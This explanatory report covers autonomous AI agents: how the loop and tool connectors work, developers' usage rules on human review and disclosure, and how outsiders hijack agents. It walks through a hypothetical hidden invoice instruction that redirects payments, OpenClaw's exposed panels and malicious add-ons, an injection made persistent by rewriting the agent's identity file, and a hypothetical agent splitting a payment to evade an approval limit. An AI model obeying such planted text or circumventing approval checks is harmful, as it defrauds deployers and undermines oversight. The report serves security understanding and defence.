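# Autonomous agents built on AI companies' models: what developers permit, the security risks, and who oversees them

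## What is an agent built on another company's model?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over several steps and can change things outside the conversation, such as by sending an email, editing a file or moving money. Its core is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Most firms that sell or run agents pay for access to a model trained by a model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and add the software that lets it act. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models.

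A chatbot without tools can list the steps of a task, but the user has to open the calendar, find the document and send the email (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An agent takes those steps itself. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines an agent as a model that directs its own process and its own use of tools, whereas older automation follows a fixed script. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), describes an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools. Engineers now usually call that software the harness, a term that United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) also uses.

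### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a furniture workshop with twelve employees subscribes to an agent that reads the invoices in its email inbox and pays them. A bookkeeping software company built the agent on another company's model, which it pays to use. The agent has four tools, which let it read messages and attachments in the inbox, look up and edit records in the accounting system, send payments from the workshop's bank account, and send email. The agent is instructed to pay any invoice that matches an order, and to ask the bookkeeper before making a payment above $2,000.

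The agent's permissions, meaning the accounts and data it can technically reach and the actions it can technically take, are wider than its instructions. With the mailbox login, it can open every message, including those about salaries. With the accounting login, it can change a supplier's bank details, and with the bank login, it can pay anyone, up to the account balance. The $2,000 limit is only a sentence in the text the model receives, unless someone also sets it at the bank or in the harness.

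### The loop

When an invoice for $840 arrives from a timber supplier, the harness and the model pass text back and forth:

1. The harness sends the model a request with the instructions, a description of each tool, and the news that an email has arrived.
2. The model returns a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and fills in its details, such as "read message 312".
3. The harness runs the call and adds the result, here the text of the invoice, to the record of the conversation.
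4. The harness sends the model the longer record, and the model returns its next tool call: look up the order, then pay $840, then email a receipt.
5. The model returns a message with no tool call in it ("Invoice paid"), and the loop ends.

This small job takes four tool calls and five requests to the model. Larger ones run much longer. OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that Codex, the company's programming agent, could make hundreds of tool calls before returning control to the user. Codex also resends the whole conversation with every request. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the harness eventually replaces a long history with a shorter version.

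According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself but emits a structured request that other software carries out. Ordinary code can therefore stop a payment before the model's request reaches the bank. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a builder can approve some tools in advance, block others and require a person's consent for the rest. When the harness refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as its result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. The loop in Anthropic's kit has no default limit on rounds or spending, so the builder has to set one.

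As of November 2026, Anthropic itself runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers. The builder's software usually receives information about what those tools did only after they have finished.

### Who controls and sees what

Five kinds of party meet in the workshop's agent, and none of them has the whole picture.

The model developer trains the model, sets the terms of use and runs the model to answer each request. It receives everything in the request, including the instructions, the tool descriptions and the full text of every invoice the agent reads. It does not receive the code behind the tools. If the harness reports "payment sent", the developer can see that message but cannot see the bank account. It may not even keep the message. Bolin notes that some OpenAI customers have an arrangement under which the company does not store their data.

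The agent builder, here the bookkeeping software company, writes the instructions and the harness and chooses which tools to offer. If it hosts the agent, it can record every call and result. The deployer, here the workshop, puts the agent to work on real accounts. It decides which logins to hand over, and it sees its own bank statement and whatever log the builder provides. The user, here the bookkeeper, gives the agent its task and answers its questions.

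An agent also deals with outside services and people. The bank decides whether to accept a payment order, but it can't tell from an order with a valid login why the agent sent it. For 21 of the 30 agents they studied, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. Suppliers have no contract with the developer or the builder, yet they write part of the text that the model reads.

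One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both trains the model and builds the harness for ChatGPT Agent, so it sees more of that product than of an agent built by a customer. Staufer and colleagues observe that when a business assembles an agent on someone else's platform, the platform's provider cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the underlying model.

### Ways to build one

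Builders reach a model through an API, the interface their software uses to send requests and receive answers. The product they choose determines how much code they must write and who runs the loop. Anthropic's *Agent SDK overview* describes three options as of November 2026. Builders can call the API directly and write the loop themselves. They can use the Agent SDK, a library that supplies the loop and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and run it on machines they operate. Or they can have Anthropic host the harness, with the tools running either in Anthropic's cloud or on their own infrastructure.

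A builder doesn't have to be a programmer, either. Thirteen of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index are business platforms, and eight of those, including Microsoft Copilot Studio and OpenAI's AgentKit, let customers build an agent on a visual canvas. The furniture workshop could have made its invoice agent this way, which would have made it both the builder and the deployer.

Harnesses are also available without a model. The newsletter writer rickhigh writes in *OpenAI Gave Away the Loop. The Meter Stayed* that by August 2026 OpenAI, SpaceXAI and DeepSeek had each published one under a licence that lets others build on it. A builder can connect such a harness to a model running on its own machines. The model's developer then receives no requests, so the description above of what developers see doesn't apply.

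### Connecting the tools

An agent needs a connector for each service it uses, and writing one for every pairing of agent and service is slow. In 2024, Anthropic introduced a common standard for connectors, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which it has since given to a foundation under the Linux Foundation. With MCP, a bank or an email provider can write one connector that works with any agent that follows the standard.

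Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), from the July 28, 2026 version, divides the work among three kinds of software. The host is the application that contains the agent. It keeps the conversation, asks for the user's consent and enforces the security rules. A server offers the tools of one service. A client runs inside the host and connects it to a single server. The workshop's host would therefore run one client for the mailbox, one for the accounting system and one for the bank.

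The design calls for servers to receive only the information they need, without access to the full conversation or to one another. This keeps the mailbox connector from accessing the bank connector directly, but the model's input still contains the text of an email and the description of the payment tool together. The agent needs both to pay an invoice it has read.

Much therefore depends on the host, and hosts vary in how much they enforce. Bolin writes that in January 2026, Codex's restrictions on commands covered only its own command tool, and tools from MCP servers had to supply their own safeguards. The July version of the protocol makes some checks easier. Each message's header now includes the tool's name, so a company's gateway can block a payment call without reading its contents. A server can also respond to a call by requesting more input, so a bank's connector could require the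 bookkeeper's confirmation before transferring any money.

The standard has spread widely. Staufer and colleagues found support for it in 20 of the 30 agents they studied. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of the July version lists almost half a billion downloads a month for the main software kits, though downloads are a poor measure of how many agents are running. The announcement also includes endorsements from Google Cloud, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business.

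### Five levels of autonomy

The same agent, with the same model and tools, can run with a person involved at every step or with nobody watching. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It names five levels after the user's remaining role. The products in the table are the paper's examples from June 2025, and several have changed since.

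| Level and user's role | The invoice agent at this level | Example, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The bookkeeper decides what to pay; the agent fills in a payment form when asked | Microsoft Copilot |
| L2, collaborator | The two divide the invoices between them, and the bookkeeper can take over the agent's share at any point | OpenAI Operator |
| L3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks for advice, such as whom to pay first when cash is short | Gemini Deep Research |
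| L4, approver | The agent works alone and stops only when it is stuck or needs consent for a risky step | Devin, a programming agent |
| L5, observer | The agent pays whatever it judges payable; the bookkeeper can read the log or switch it off | The AI Scientist, a research system |

With its $2,000 rule, the workshop's agent is at L4, which is ordinary for a business agent. Staufer and colleagues place deployed business agents mostly between L3 and L5, and note that an event such as a new email can trigger them without human involvement. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents, so their ratings reflect what the products offer. Customers may configure the agents more tightly.

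Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only add up invoices may do little damage even if it runs unsupervised all night, while an agent with a bank login that asks before every payment can still cause a large loss if the user carelessly approves one. The autonomy levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. Feng and colleagues argue that if an L4 agent needs only a quick approval to do what an L5 agent does alone, the two are about equally risky.

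### Three ways it can go wrong

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an early agent that worked through a web browser. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) sorts the agent's dangers by who is at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a harmful mistake, or a hostile website. Anthropic used much the same division in 2026, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026). NIST also separates attacks on a model from harmful behaviour by a model that nobody has tampered with, though its request left out the use of agents for cyberattacks.

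An outsider can take over the agent through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. For example, a fraudster could email the workshop an invoice with an instruction, in white type on a white background, to update the timber supplier's account number because the supplier has changed banks. The bookkeeper would not see this line, but the model receives it as text in the same input as the workshop's own instructions and may act on it.

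The agent can also exceed its instructions without an attacker's involvement. It might pay an invoice twice because it mistook a reminder for a new bill, or get a $6,000 invoice past the approval rule by splitting it into three payments of $2,000. OpenAI gave a large transfer to the wrong party as an example of a severe mistake, and at launch it trained Operator to refuse all banking transactions. On a bank statement, such a mistake can look just like the fraudster's work. To tell them apart, someone has to check the record of the loop for what the model had read before it called the payment tool.

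The owner may also mean harm. A fraud ring could take out the same subscription as the workshop, give the agent a list of small firms, and have it email them invoices for goods they never ordered and answer their queries. This agent is doing what its owner wants and has not been hijacked, so a model that followed instructions more reliably would make the fraud more effective.

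## What do model developers allow customers' agents to do?

All customers must accept the same usage policy before they can use a developer's model. This policy is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google allow everything else, and most builders can put an agent on the market without asking the developer first. As of December 2026, none of the three usage policies limits how long an agent may run, how many steps it may take or how much money it may move. The companies require a person's involvement only where an action could seriously affect someone, and each defines those cases differently.

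### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI's rules were much stricter at first. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) begins in February 2021, when the company clarified that customers could not build tweet or Instagram generators. That November, it still divided uses into those it would almost always approve and those it disallowed. In March 2022, it reorganised the rules under the heading "App Review".

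OpenAI ended the system in two steps. From October 25, 2022, builders still had to submit their applications but no longer had to wait for an answer, as long as they followed the policies. From November 9, they no longer had to register applications, and OpenAI would look for violations using both automated and manual methods.

The changelog gives no reason for the change. In 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had published joint best practices that named prior approval as one way to enforce usage rules, according to Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, a survey of 30 developers' rules from April 2024. Prior approval suits products with a single purpose, because a reviewer can tell from a form whether an application writes tweets. But an agent with a web browser can write tweets, pay bills and apply for jobs, and its builder may not know which of these customers will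 ask for. Monitoring shows what customers do with the agent, but only after they have started using it.

OpenAI merged its rules on applications and on content in February 2023 and adopted one set of policies for all its products in October 2025. The latest revision, published on October 21, 2026 and in force since November 20, requires prior approval for national security, law enforcement or intelligence work, and for services that pass on direct access to OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), the first requirement writes existing principles into the policy. A company that only uses a model to power its own product, like the workshop's bookkeeping supplier, still needs no approval.

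### When a person has to review

OpenAI forbids customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". The rule covers any step, such as a decision, a transaction or the filing of a form, that materially affects someone's rights, safety, access to essential services or other important interests. OpenAI gives a dozen examples of sensitive areas, including employment, housing, credit, insurance, medicine, migration and critical infrastructure.

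The previous version, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), had "decisions" where the new one has "actions". OpenAI calls the change a clarification, but it matters for agents. An agent that files a client's benefits claim makes no decision about the client, but a mistake in the form could cost the client the money. OpenAI does not specify who must do the review or whether it must come before the action.

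Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) is more exact, making customers responsible for ensuring that the agents they build or deploy follow the policy, including in what the agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems. The current version took effect on November 12, 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), most of the changes clarify existing rules, with new examples for a model that now does longer and more independent work.

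The longer rules apply to what Anthropic calls high-risk recommendations in eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing and employment. A qualified person must review each recommendation before anyone receives it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs training or experience in the field, a licence where the law requires one, and the authority to change the result. The customer must also tell the people affected that AI was involved.

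Anthropic doesn't require human review for some outcomes that wholly favour the person. Where the law allows it, an insurer's agent may pay a claim in full without a reviewer, but it needs one to refuse the claim or reduce the amount. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) applied the rules only to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 version applies them when the model advises or decides about an individual, so an employer that has an agent rate its staff now clearly needs a reviewer.

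When vehicles, industrial machinery, medical devices or other equipment that could injure someone act on the model's output without a person's approval, Anthropic requires other safeguards. Suppose the furniture workshop let an agent run its wood-drying kiln. A qualified person would have to be able to watch the kiln and stop it at any time, and the kiln would have to shut down or hold a safe state if the connection to Anthropic failed. The maximum temperature would have to be set in the kiln's own controller, or in another controller that does not depend on the model's output. The kiln would then stay within its limit even if an agent that had misread a sensor, or been taken over by an attacker, tried to set it to 300 degrees.

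Google spreads its rules over several documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), last modified December 17, 2024, forbids automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in high-risk domains unless a human supervises. Supervision could mean much less than reviewing each decision. A clause on agents in Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), effective March 23, 2026, makes the customer solely responsible for what an agent does and for supervising it in production. It also says: "You will not automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation." If Google's computer-use tool requests confirmation before a purchase, for example, the customer may not program the harness to approve it automatically.

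Google is stricter than Anthropic in some fields. Its API terms prohibit clinical practice and medical advice, as well as the use of its robotics models for safety-critical work, including in healthcare and transport. Anthropic allows much of this if the customer puts a reviewer or safety limits in place.

### Disclosure, security work and penalties

Of the three developers, only Anthropic has a general rule that people must be told they are dealing with AI. Consumer-facing chatbots, and agents that communicate directly with outside users, must disclose this at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. OpenAI's policy bans deceit and impersonation but has no such rule. However, OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) told users of its own agent product in July 2025 not to conceal AI's role in a task. Google forbids presenting generated content as solely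 human work in order to deceive.

Security testing is harder to regulate, because the same search for weak points can help a system's owner or an attacker. Anthropic lets customers look for vulnerabilities in systems they own or have the owner's authorisation to test, or within a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to report flaws. OpenAI bars breaking into other people's systems and does not state an exception for tests the owner has agreed to. Google bars phishing, malware and disruption of other people's infrastructure, but says it may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes.

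Secondhand accounts of these rules need checking against the originals. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared five developers' terms as of November 2025. Its overview lists no Google ban on compromising computer systems, but the security section of Google's policy, which has not changed since 2024, contains the bans just described.

All three companies monitor use for violations. Anthropic may respond with a warning, throttling (accepting fewer requests from the customer in a given time), limits on access, suspension or termination. It also runs safeguards that block some outputs immediately, and it notes that a block does not necessarily mean the customer broke a rule. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, a help page on enforcement, describes automated systems backed by human reviewers. Google notifies customers of confirmed violations,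 and customers who repeatedly violate the rules can lose access to its AI products or have their whole Google account restricted.

| | OpenAI, November 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 | Google, December 2024 and March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review | For high-stakes actions in sensitive areas; reviewer's qualifications left open | By a qualified person, before high-risk advice or decisions take effect; someone able to stop dangerous equipment | Supervision of automated decisions that harm people's rights; no automatic bypass of confirmation requests |
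| Telling people they are dealing with AI | No general duty; deceit and impersonation banned | At the start of a chat or in the interface; also to people affected by high-risk advice or decisions | No general duty; ban on deceptively claiming that only a human made the content |
| Security work | Ban on breaching others' systems; no stated exception for authorised tests | Allowed on one's own systems, with the owner's consent or within a bug bounty | Ban on phishing, malware and disruption; exceptions possible |
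| Enforcement | Loss of access or other penalties; appeal possible | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination | Notice, then restrictions for repeated violations; appeal possible |

### Does anyone cap autonomy?

None of these rules sets a general limit on autonomy. If OpenAI's requirement means review beforehand, it holds an agent to L4 or below on Feng and colleagues' five-level scale for a high-stakes step, because a person has to approve that step. The agent may run at L5 for everything else. Anthropic's rule for machines allows L5, because the person only watches and can switch the equipment off. Google's ban on bypassing confirmations comes closest to a general limit, but it applies only when a request for confirmation appears, and it does not require builders to create one.

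The companies have also restricted particular activities. In its July 2025 guidance, OpenAI told users of ChatGPT agent not to automate stock trades or other investment transactions of any amount. Klyman found that AI21 Labs had a broader rule as of 2024. It barred customers from automatically posting its models' output to any public site where more than 100 people might see it, even if the content was harmless. That rule would prohibit a large share of today's customer-service and marketing agents.

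For agents in its own products, OpenAI leaves the degree of supervision to the user. Under its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, users of "dots" and related agentic features decide what access and authority to give these agents, and must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. If an agent makes purchases, users must monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. Google's *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, in a version from November 2025, likewise left configuring and supervising agents to the customer.

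Other developers require less. Davidson and colleagues found that in November 2025, xAI had a single clause on high-stakes automation, and DeepSeek was the only one of the five developers without specific requirements for such uses. DeepSeek did prohibit giving professional advice without a professional's involvement.

### The invoice agent under these rules

If the workshop's agent runs on Claude, Anthropic's policy does not require anyone to review its payments. The policy's high-risk financial uses are investment recommendations, tax help for individuals, and credit decisions, and paying a timber supplier is none of these. Anthropic also exempts business operations that do not advise or decide about a specific individual, and actions that carry out a decision a person has already made. The workshop decided to buy the timber when it placed the order. Its $2,000 approval rule is its own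 precaution, which the policy does not require.

OpenAI's wording is harder to apply. It lists financial activities as a sensitive area and says transactions may need review, but only if they materially affect a person. An $840 payment to a timber company almost certainly does not. Withholding $6,000 from a self-employed carpenter might, and OpenAI sets no dollar threshold for review. Google's rule also depends on harm to an individual's rights. A careful builder using either company's model would therefore have the agent ask before refusing an individual's invoice, as well as before paying a large one.

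If the workshop also lets the agent set employees' overtime pay or decide which customers may pay in instalments, Anthropic requires a qualified reviewer, because pay and credit are both on its high-risk list. The workshop must also tell the employee or customer that AI was involved.

It is unclear whether a clerk at the timber company who receives the agent's emails counts as an outside user under Anthropic's disclosure rule. But Anthropic separately forbids using fake personas to convince people that they are dealing with a human, so signing the receipts with an invented bookkeeper's name would be a mistake. A line saying that an AI agent sent the message avoids the problem with all three developers.

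Developers also restrict whether the bookkeeping software company can use its records of the agent's work to train a cheaper model of its own. OpenAI forbids this if the new model is meant to replace one of OpenAI's, and its November revision extends the ban to supplying labels, scores or corrections for the training. Anthropic requires prior authorisation to train any AI model on Claude's outputs, and Google forbids using its service to develop competing models. Klyman counts such clauses among the ways developers keep customers from becoming competitors.

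Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives builders further guidance. Its examples of forbidden uses include unauthorised or fraudulent financial transactions and payment processing, which could be misread as a ban on paying invoices. Anthropic introduced the page in August 2025 as a supplement to its usage policy, and the text online in July 2026 predates the current version of that policy.

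That text was never a separate set of rules, and the November policy takes precedence where the two differ. Most of the text's examples, such as malware, fake accounts and attacks that flood a server with traffic, have counterparts in the policy. Facial recognition is an exception. The page bars agents from using it at all, while the policy's section on surveillance allows analysis that people have agreed to.

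### What terms cannot do

A developer can check some rules against the text that passes through its API. If a customer's agent writes phishing emails, for example, they appear in the model's output. Human review is much harder to verify because it happens outside the API. The harness may record that a bookkeeper approved a payment, but the developer would receive the same text if the bookkeeper had clicked without reading the invoice, or if a script had clicked instead.

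Terms also bind only the people who accept them. The fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice has no contract with the developer, and a clause making the workshop responsible for its agent doesn't help the model ignore that instruction. The fraud ring did accept the terms, but broke them. If its members lose their account, they can try to open another. Anthropic forbids this too, but can enforce the ban only if it recognises them.

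Honest customers may break rules without knowing it. Davidson and colleagues point out that people rarely read terms of service, that the language is often vague, and that companies revise the terms at irregular intervals. New policies from Anthropic and OpenAI took effect eight days apart in November 2026, so a firm that offers its agent on both companies' models had to check two sets of changes in two weeks.

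Outsiders have little way to tell how well developers enforce their policies. According to Klyman, a 2023 review of ten leading developers found that only three disclosed how they enforced their policies and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them. OpenAI and Google now offer appeals, and all three companies describe their penalties, but the policies contain no figures on how often the companies impose those penalties.

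The published rules may not apply to every customer. OpenAI grants exceptions to partners case by case, and Anthropic may adapt its restrictions in contracts with government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. Klyman warned in 2024 that such private terms can mislead regulators and the public about how companies use the models.

Developers have the least control over open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's survey released such models and attached use restrictions through a licence or terms of service. The licence for Falcon 180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, forbade a short list of uses, including harming minors and spreading disinformation, and barred customers from offering the model to others through an API without permission. Stability AI prohibited more than 45 uses. Other developers released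 models under general-purpose licences such as Apache 2.0, which has no use restrictions. Several policies changed while Klyman was writing, so builders need to check the licence of the exact model they download.

Klyman considers strict enforcement nearly impossible once a model runs on the customer's own machines, because the developer receives no requests and has no account to suspend. The developer could sue, but as of 2024 no court had tested the use restrictions in one common family of licences for such models. Klyman still expects the restrictions to have some effect, since most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear rule even when nobody is checking. If the workshop's supplier switched to such a model, it might well keep following the licence. The fraud ring could also switch, and it would then no longer risk losing its account.

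## How can an outsider take over an agent?

An outsider can take over an agent by putting text where the model will read it, so that the model issues the attacker's commands. An outsider can also attack the software around the model through its add-ons, control panel or stored passwords. During 2026, developers made their models much harder to hijack with known attacks, but no one has found a way to rule out hijacking.

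### Why prompt injection works

A language model has no fixed boundary between instructions and data, unlike an accounting program, whose code treats a comment field as data and so does not act on the words "pay this twice" stored there. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that even if the user supplies instructions and data separately, the model receives them as a single stream. Markers in the text show where each part begins, but the model has only learned from training to respect them and sometimes fails to.

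*AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, divides the model's input into the builder's standing instructions, the user's message, and everything the agent has fetched, such as documents, web pages and tool results. The model should follow the builder and the user, but not any instructions in the fetched material. In a prompt injection, an attacker places text in that material, and the model treats the text as an instruction.

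The doctored invoice from the furniture workshop example would work like this:

1. The fraudster emails an invoice in the timber supplier's name, with the white-on-white line about a new bank account.
2. The harness extracts the text of the invoice. The colour disappears, so the visible and hidden lines reach the model looking the same.
3. If the model treats the fraudster's line as part of the job, it returns a tool call to change the supplier's bank details.
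4. The harness runs the call, because the agent has permission to edit supplier records.
5. The model pays the $840 to the new account. Payments for the supplier's genuine invoices will go there too until someone corrects the record.

The fraudster has not broken into anything, and the agent has used only permissions the workshop gave it. The line can look like an ordinary notice that a supplier has changed banks, so a filter that searches for commands such as "ignore your instructions" would let it through.

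The attack is also easy to repeat. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target, as Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which reports the model's safety tests.

### Private data, outside text and a way out

A hijacked agent can do only what its tools allow. An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent has access to private data, reads text that outsiders can write, and can send data out. The workshop's agent meets all three conditions through email alone. Its mailbox contains messages about salaries, anyone can email it, and it can send email to any address.

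Even a tool that only opens web pages can leak data, because the agent can include stolen text in the address of a page it requests from the attacker's server. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user.

Builders often create this combination one tool at a time. An agent that reads invoices and drafts replies for the bookkeeper to send is fairly safe. If the builder later lets it send the replies itself, an outsider can get the salary letters in the mailbox, even though nothing about the mailbox has changed.

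An attacker needs less to steal money or destroy records, because the agent only has to read outside text and have a tool that can do the damage. Removing the email tool would therefore protect the workshop's salary letters, but an attacker could still use the agent to take money from its bank account.

### OpenClaw, January to May 2026

The programmer Peter Steinberger created OpenClaw, a free agent that people install on their own computers or rented servers and connect to a model and to their email, chat accounts and files. It spread quickly in January 2026, and attackers soon found ways to break in without fooling the model. ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities*, a page on a community website, collects what security firms reported up to February 9.

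Many OpenClaw installations had a control panel that anyone on the internet could reach. By default, OpenClaw accepted connections from any network, not just from the machine it ran on. It also skipped the login for connections that seemed to come from that machine. Many owners ran it behind a second program that forwards visitors' requests, which made every visitor appear to be connecting locally. Whoever reached such a panel could read the owner's files, emails and chats, and run commands.

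Censys, SecurityScorecard and Shodan, which scan the internet for exposed systems, produced different counts:

| Source, as listed by ClawDocs | Date in 2026 | Exposed installations | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | January 31 | 21,639 | Internet-wide scan |
| SecurityScorecard | February 2 | 40,214 | Search for the control panel's icon |
| Shodan | February 9 | 42,665 | Search for the software's technical signature |
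| Follow-up scans, no firm named | February 9 | More than 135,000 | Broader detection |

Part of the difference is growth, since Censys had counted only about 1,000 installations less than a week before its January figure. But the last two counts have the same date, so differences in method matter at least as much. The firms also disagreed about how many of these installations an attacker could use. Of the 42,665 that Shodan found, 15,200 (36%) would let an outsider run commands. The security firm JFrog found serious login flaws in 93.4% of the installations it could reach. None of these figures measures actual break-ins.

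An owner who had not exposed the panel could still lose control of it by clicking a malicious link, which made the panel send its login details to the attacker. OpenClaw fixed this flaw on January 30.

Outsiders could also take over an agent through add-ons, which OpenClaw calls skills. These consist largely of written instructions that the agent follows with all of its permissions. The owner installs an add-on so that the agent will follow its instructions, so a malicious one doesn't need to disguise them as data. Anyone with a week-old account on the code-sharing site GitHub could publish an add-on on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, without a security review.

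The security firms Koi Security, Snyk and Bitdefender examined the add-ons in early February. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined them between February and May.

| Firm | Date in 2026 | Malicious add-ons | What it examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | February 4 | 341 (12%) | All 2,857 add-ons then on ClawHub |
| Snyk | February 5 | 76 confirmed (2%) | 3,984 add-ons from ClawHub and a second site |
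| Bitdefender | Early February | Nearly 900 | Share of add-ons: about 20% in ClawDocs, about 17% in Unit 42's article |
| Unit 42 | February to May | 5 | Add-ons that ClawHub's new screening had not blocked |

Snyk counted only confirmed malicious code. It found security flaws in 1,467 add-ons, but many of those could be careless mistakes. All of these firms sell protection against such threats, which is a reason to be careful with the highest figure. Even by Snyk's count, about one add-on in 50 was malicious.

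Among the 341 that Koi found, 335 installed a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets from Macs. Attackers disguised them as trading tools, YouTube utilities and automatic updaters, and uploaded them within three days in late January.

An attacker with a stolen password or API key can use the owner's accounts without going through the agent. OX Security found that OpenClaw stored its keys unencrypted and kept backup copies after the owner had removed them. According to Snyk, 283 add-ons contained instructions for the agent to pass keys through the model's input, and the keys could then end up in logs. On January 31, the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook, a separate social network for agents, had left its database open to anyone. The database held 1.5 million access tokens, which work like passwords.

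Prompt injection also worked on OpenClaw, and its effects could outlast the conversation in which it began. Researchers at Zenity Labs placed instructions in a Google document. When OpenClaw read the document, it connected itself to a chat account the researchers controlled. Through that account, they had it write their instructions into the file that defines the agent's identity. The agent loads this file each time it starts, so restarting it no longer removed the attacker.

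ClawHub began screening add-ons for malware in February. Unit 42 found five malicious add-ons that the screening had missed, and OpenClaw deleted them after the team reported them. One add-on's author had padded a file with 22 megabytes of filler because many scanners skip very large files. Another add-on posed as a financial adviser and fetched its product links from the publisher's server each time it ran. The publisher earned referral fees and could change the agent's recommendations after installation. Malware scanners have little to detect in such an add-on because it only gives biased advice.

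### The Trajectory Labs test

In July 2026, the testing firm Trajectory Labs ran the same prompt injections against two programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic commissioned the test and published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The test used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and the testers ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that could do irreversible harm, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

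The testers ran each product in two permission modes. In one mode, called auto mode in Claude Code and Auto-review in Codex, an automated check reviews the agent's actions. In the other, the agent acts without approval.

| Product and mode | Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, bypassPermissions | The same three | 0.09% on average |
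| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

For Codex, the percentages correspond to 42 successes in 720 attempts with the automated check and 137 in 720 without it, so the check stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The 0.09% for Claude corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts across three models. The Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode, and two successes are too few to show how much auto mode adds.

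The comparison between the companies needs caution. Anthropic paid for it, and OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results. Both products used a browser connection written by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. The attackers had developed their attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, which might favour attacks on Claude unless Anthropic has since fixed the weaknesses they exploited.

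The true success rate could be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent, it would be below about 0.4% with 95% confidence (a rule of thumb is to divide 3 by the number of attempts). But each scenario was attempted ten times, and an attack that has failed once against the same software will probably fail again. If all ten repeats always had the same outcome, the test would contain only 72 separate results, and the upper limit would be about 4%. The right limit lies between these two figures. It applies only to attacks like the 72 tested, and a real attacker could invent a different one.

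### What happens when attackers keep trying

A low success rate per attempt can still add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

At the 5.83% success rate measured for Codex with Auto-review, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. At a 0.09% success rate, the chance is about 2%. But even at that lower rate, an attacker who emails 1,000 similar agents has about a 59% chance of hijacking at least one.

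Real attempts are rarely independent, and measured success rates usually rise more slowly than the formula predicts. Gray Swan, a security testing company, runs a benchmark of injections collected from public competitions. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a single attempt on this benchmark succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, and 20.0% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. The formula predicts 38% for 15 attempts. The measured rate is lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others, and extra attempts on the hard ones mostly fail.

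An older result shows the same effect more strongly. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, success would have been practically certain after 50. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, so a model's attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the setting and the number of attempts.

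The formula can also understate the risk to a defender. If a malicious email works against one company's agent, it may well work against every other agent with the same model and harness, so they can all fail on the same day.

### Attackers who adapt

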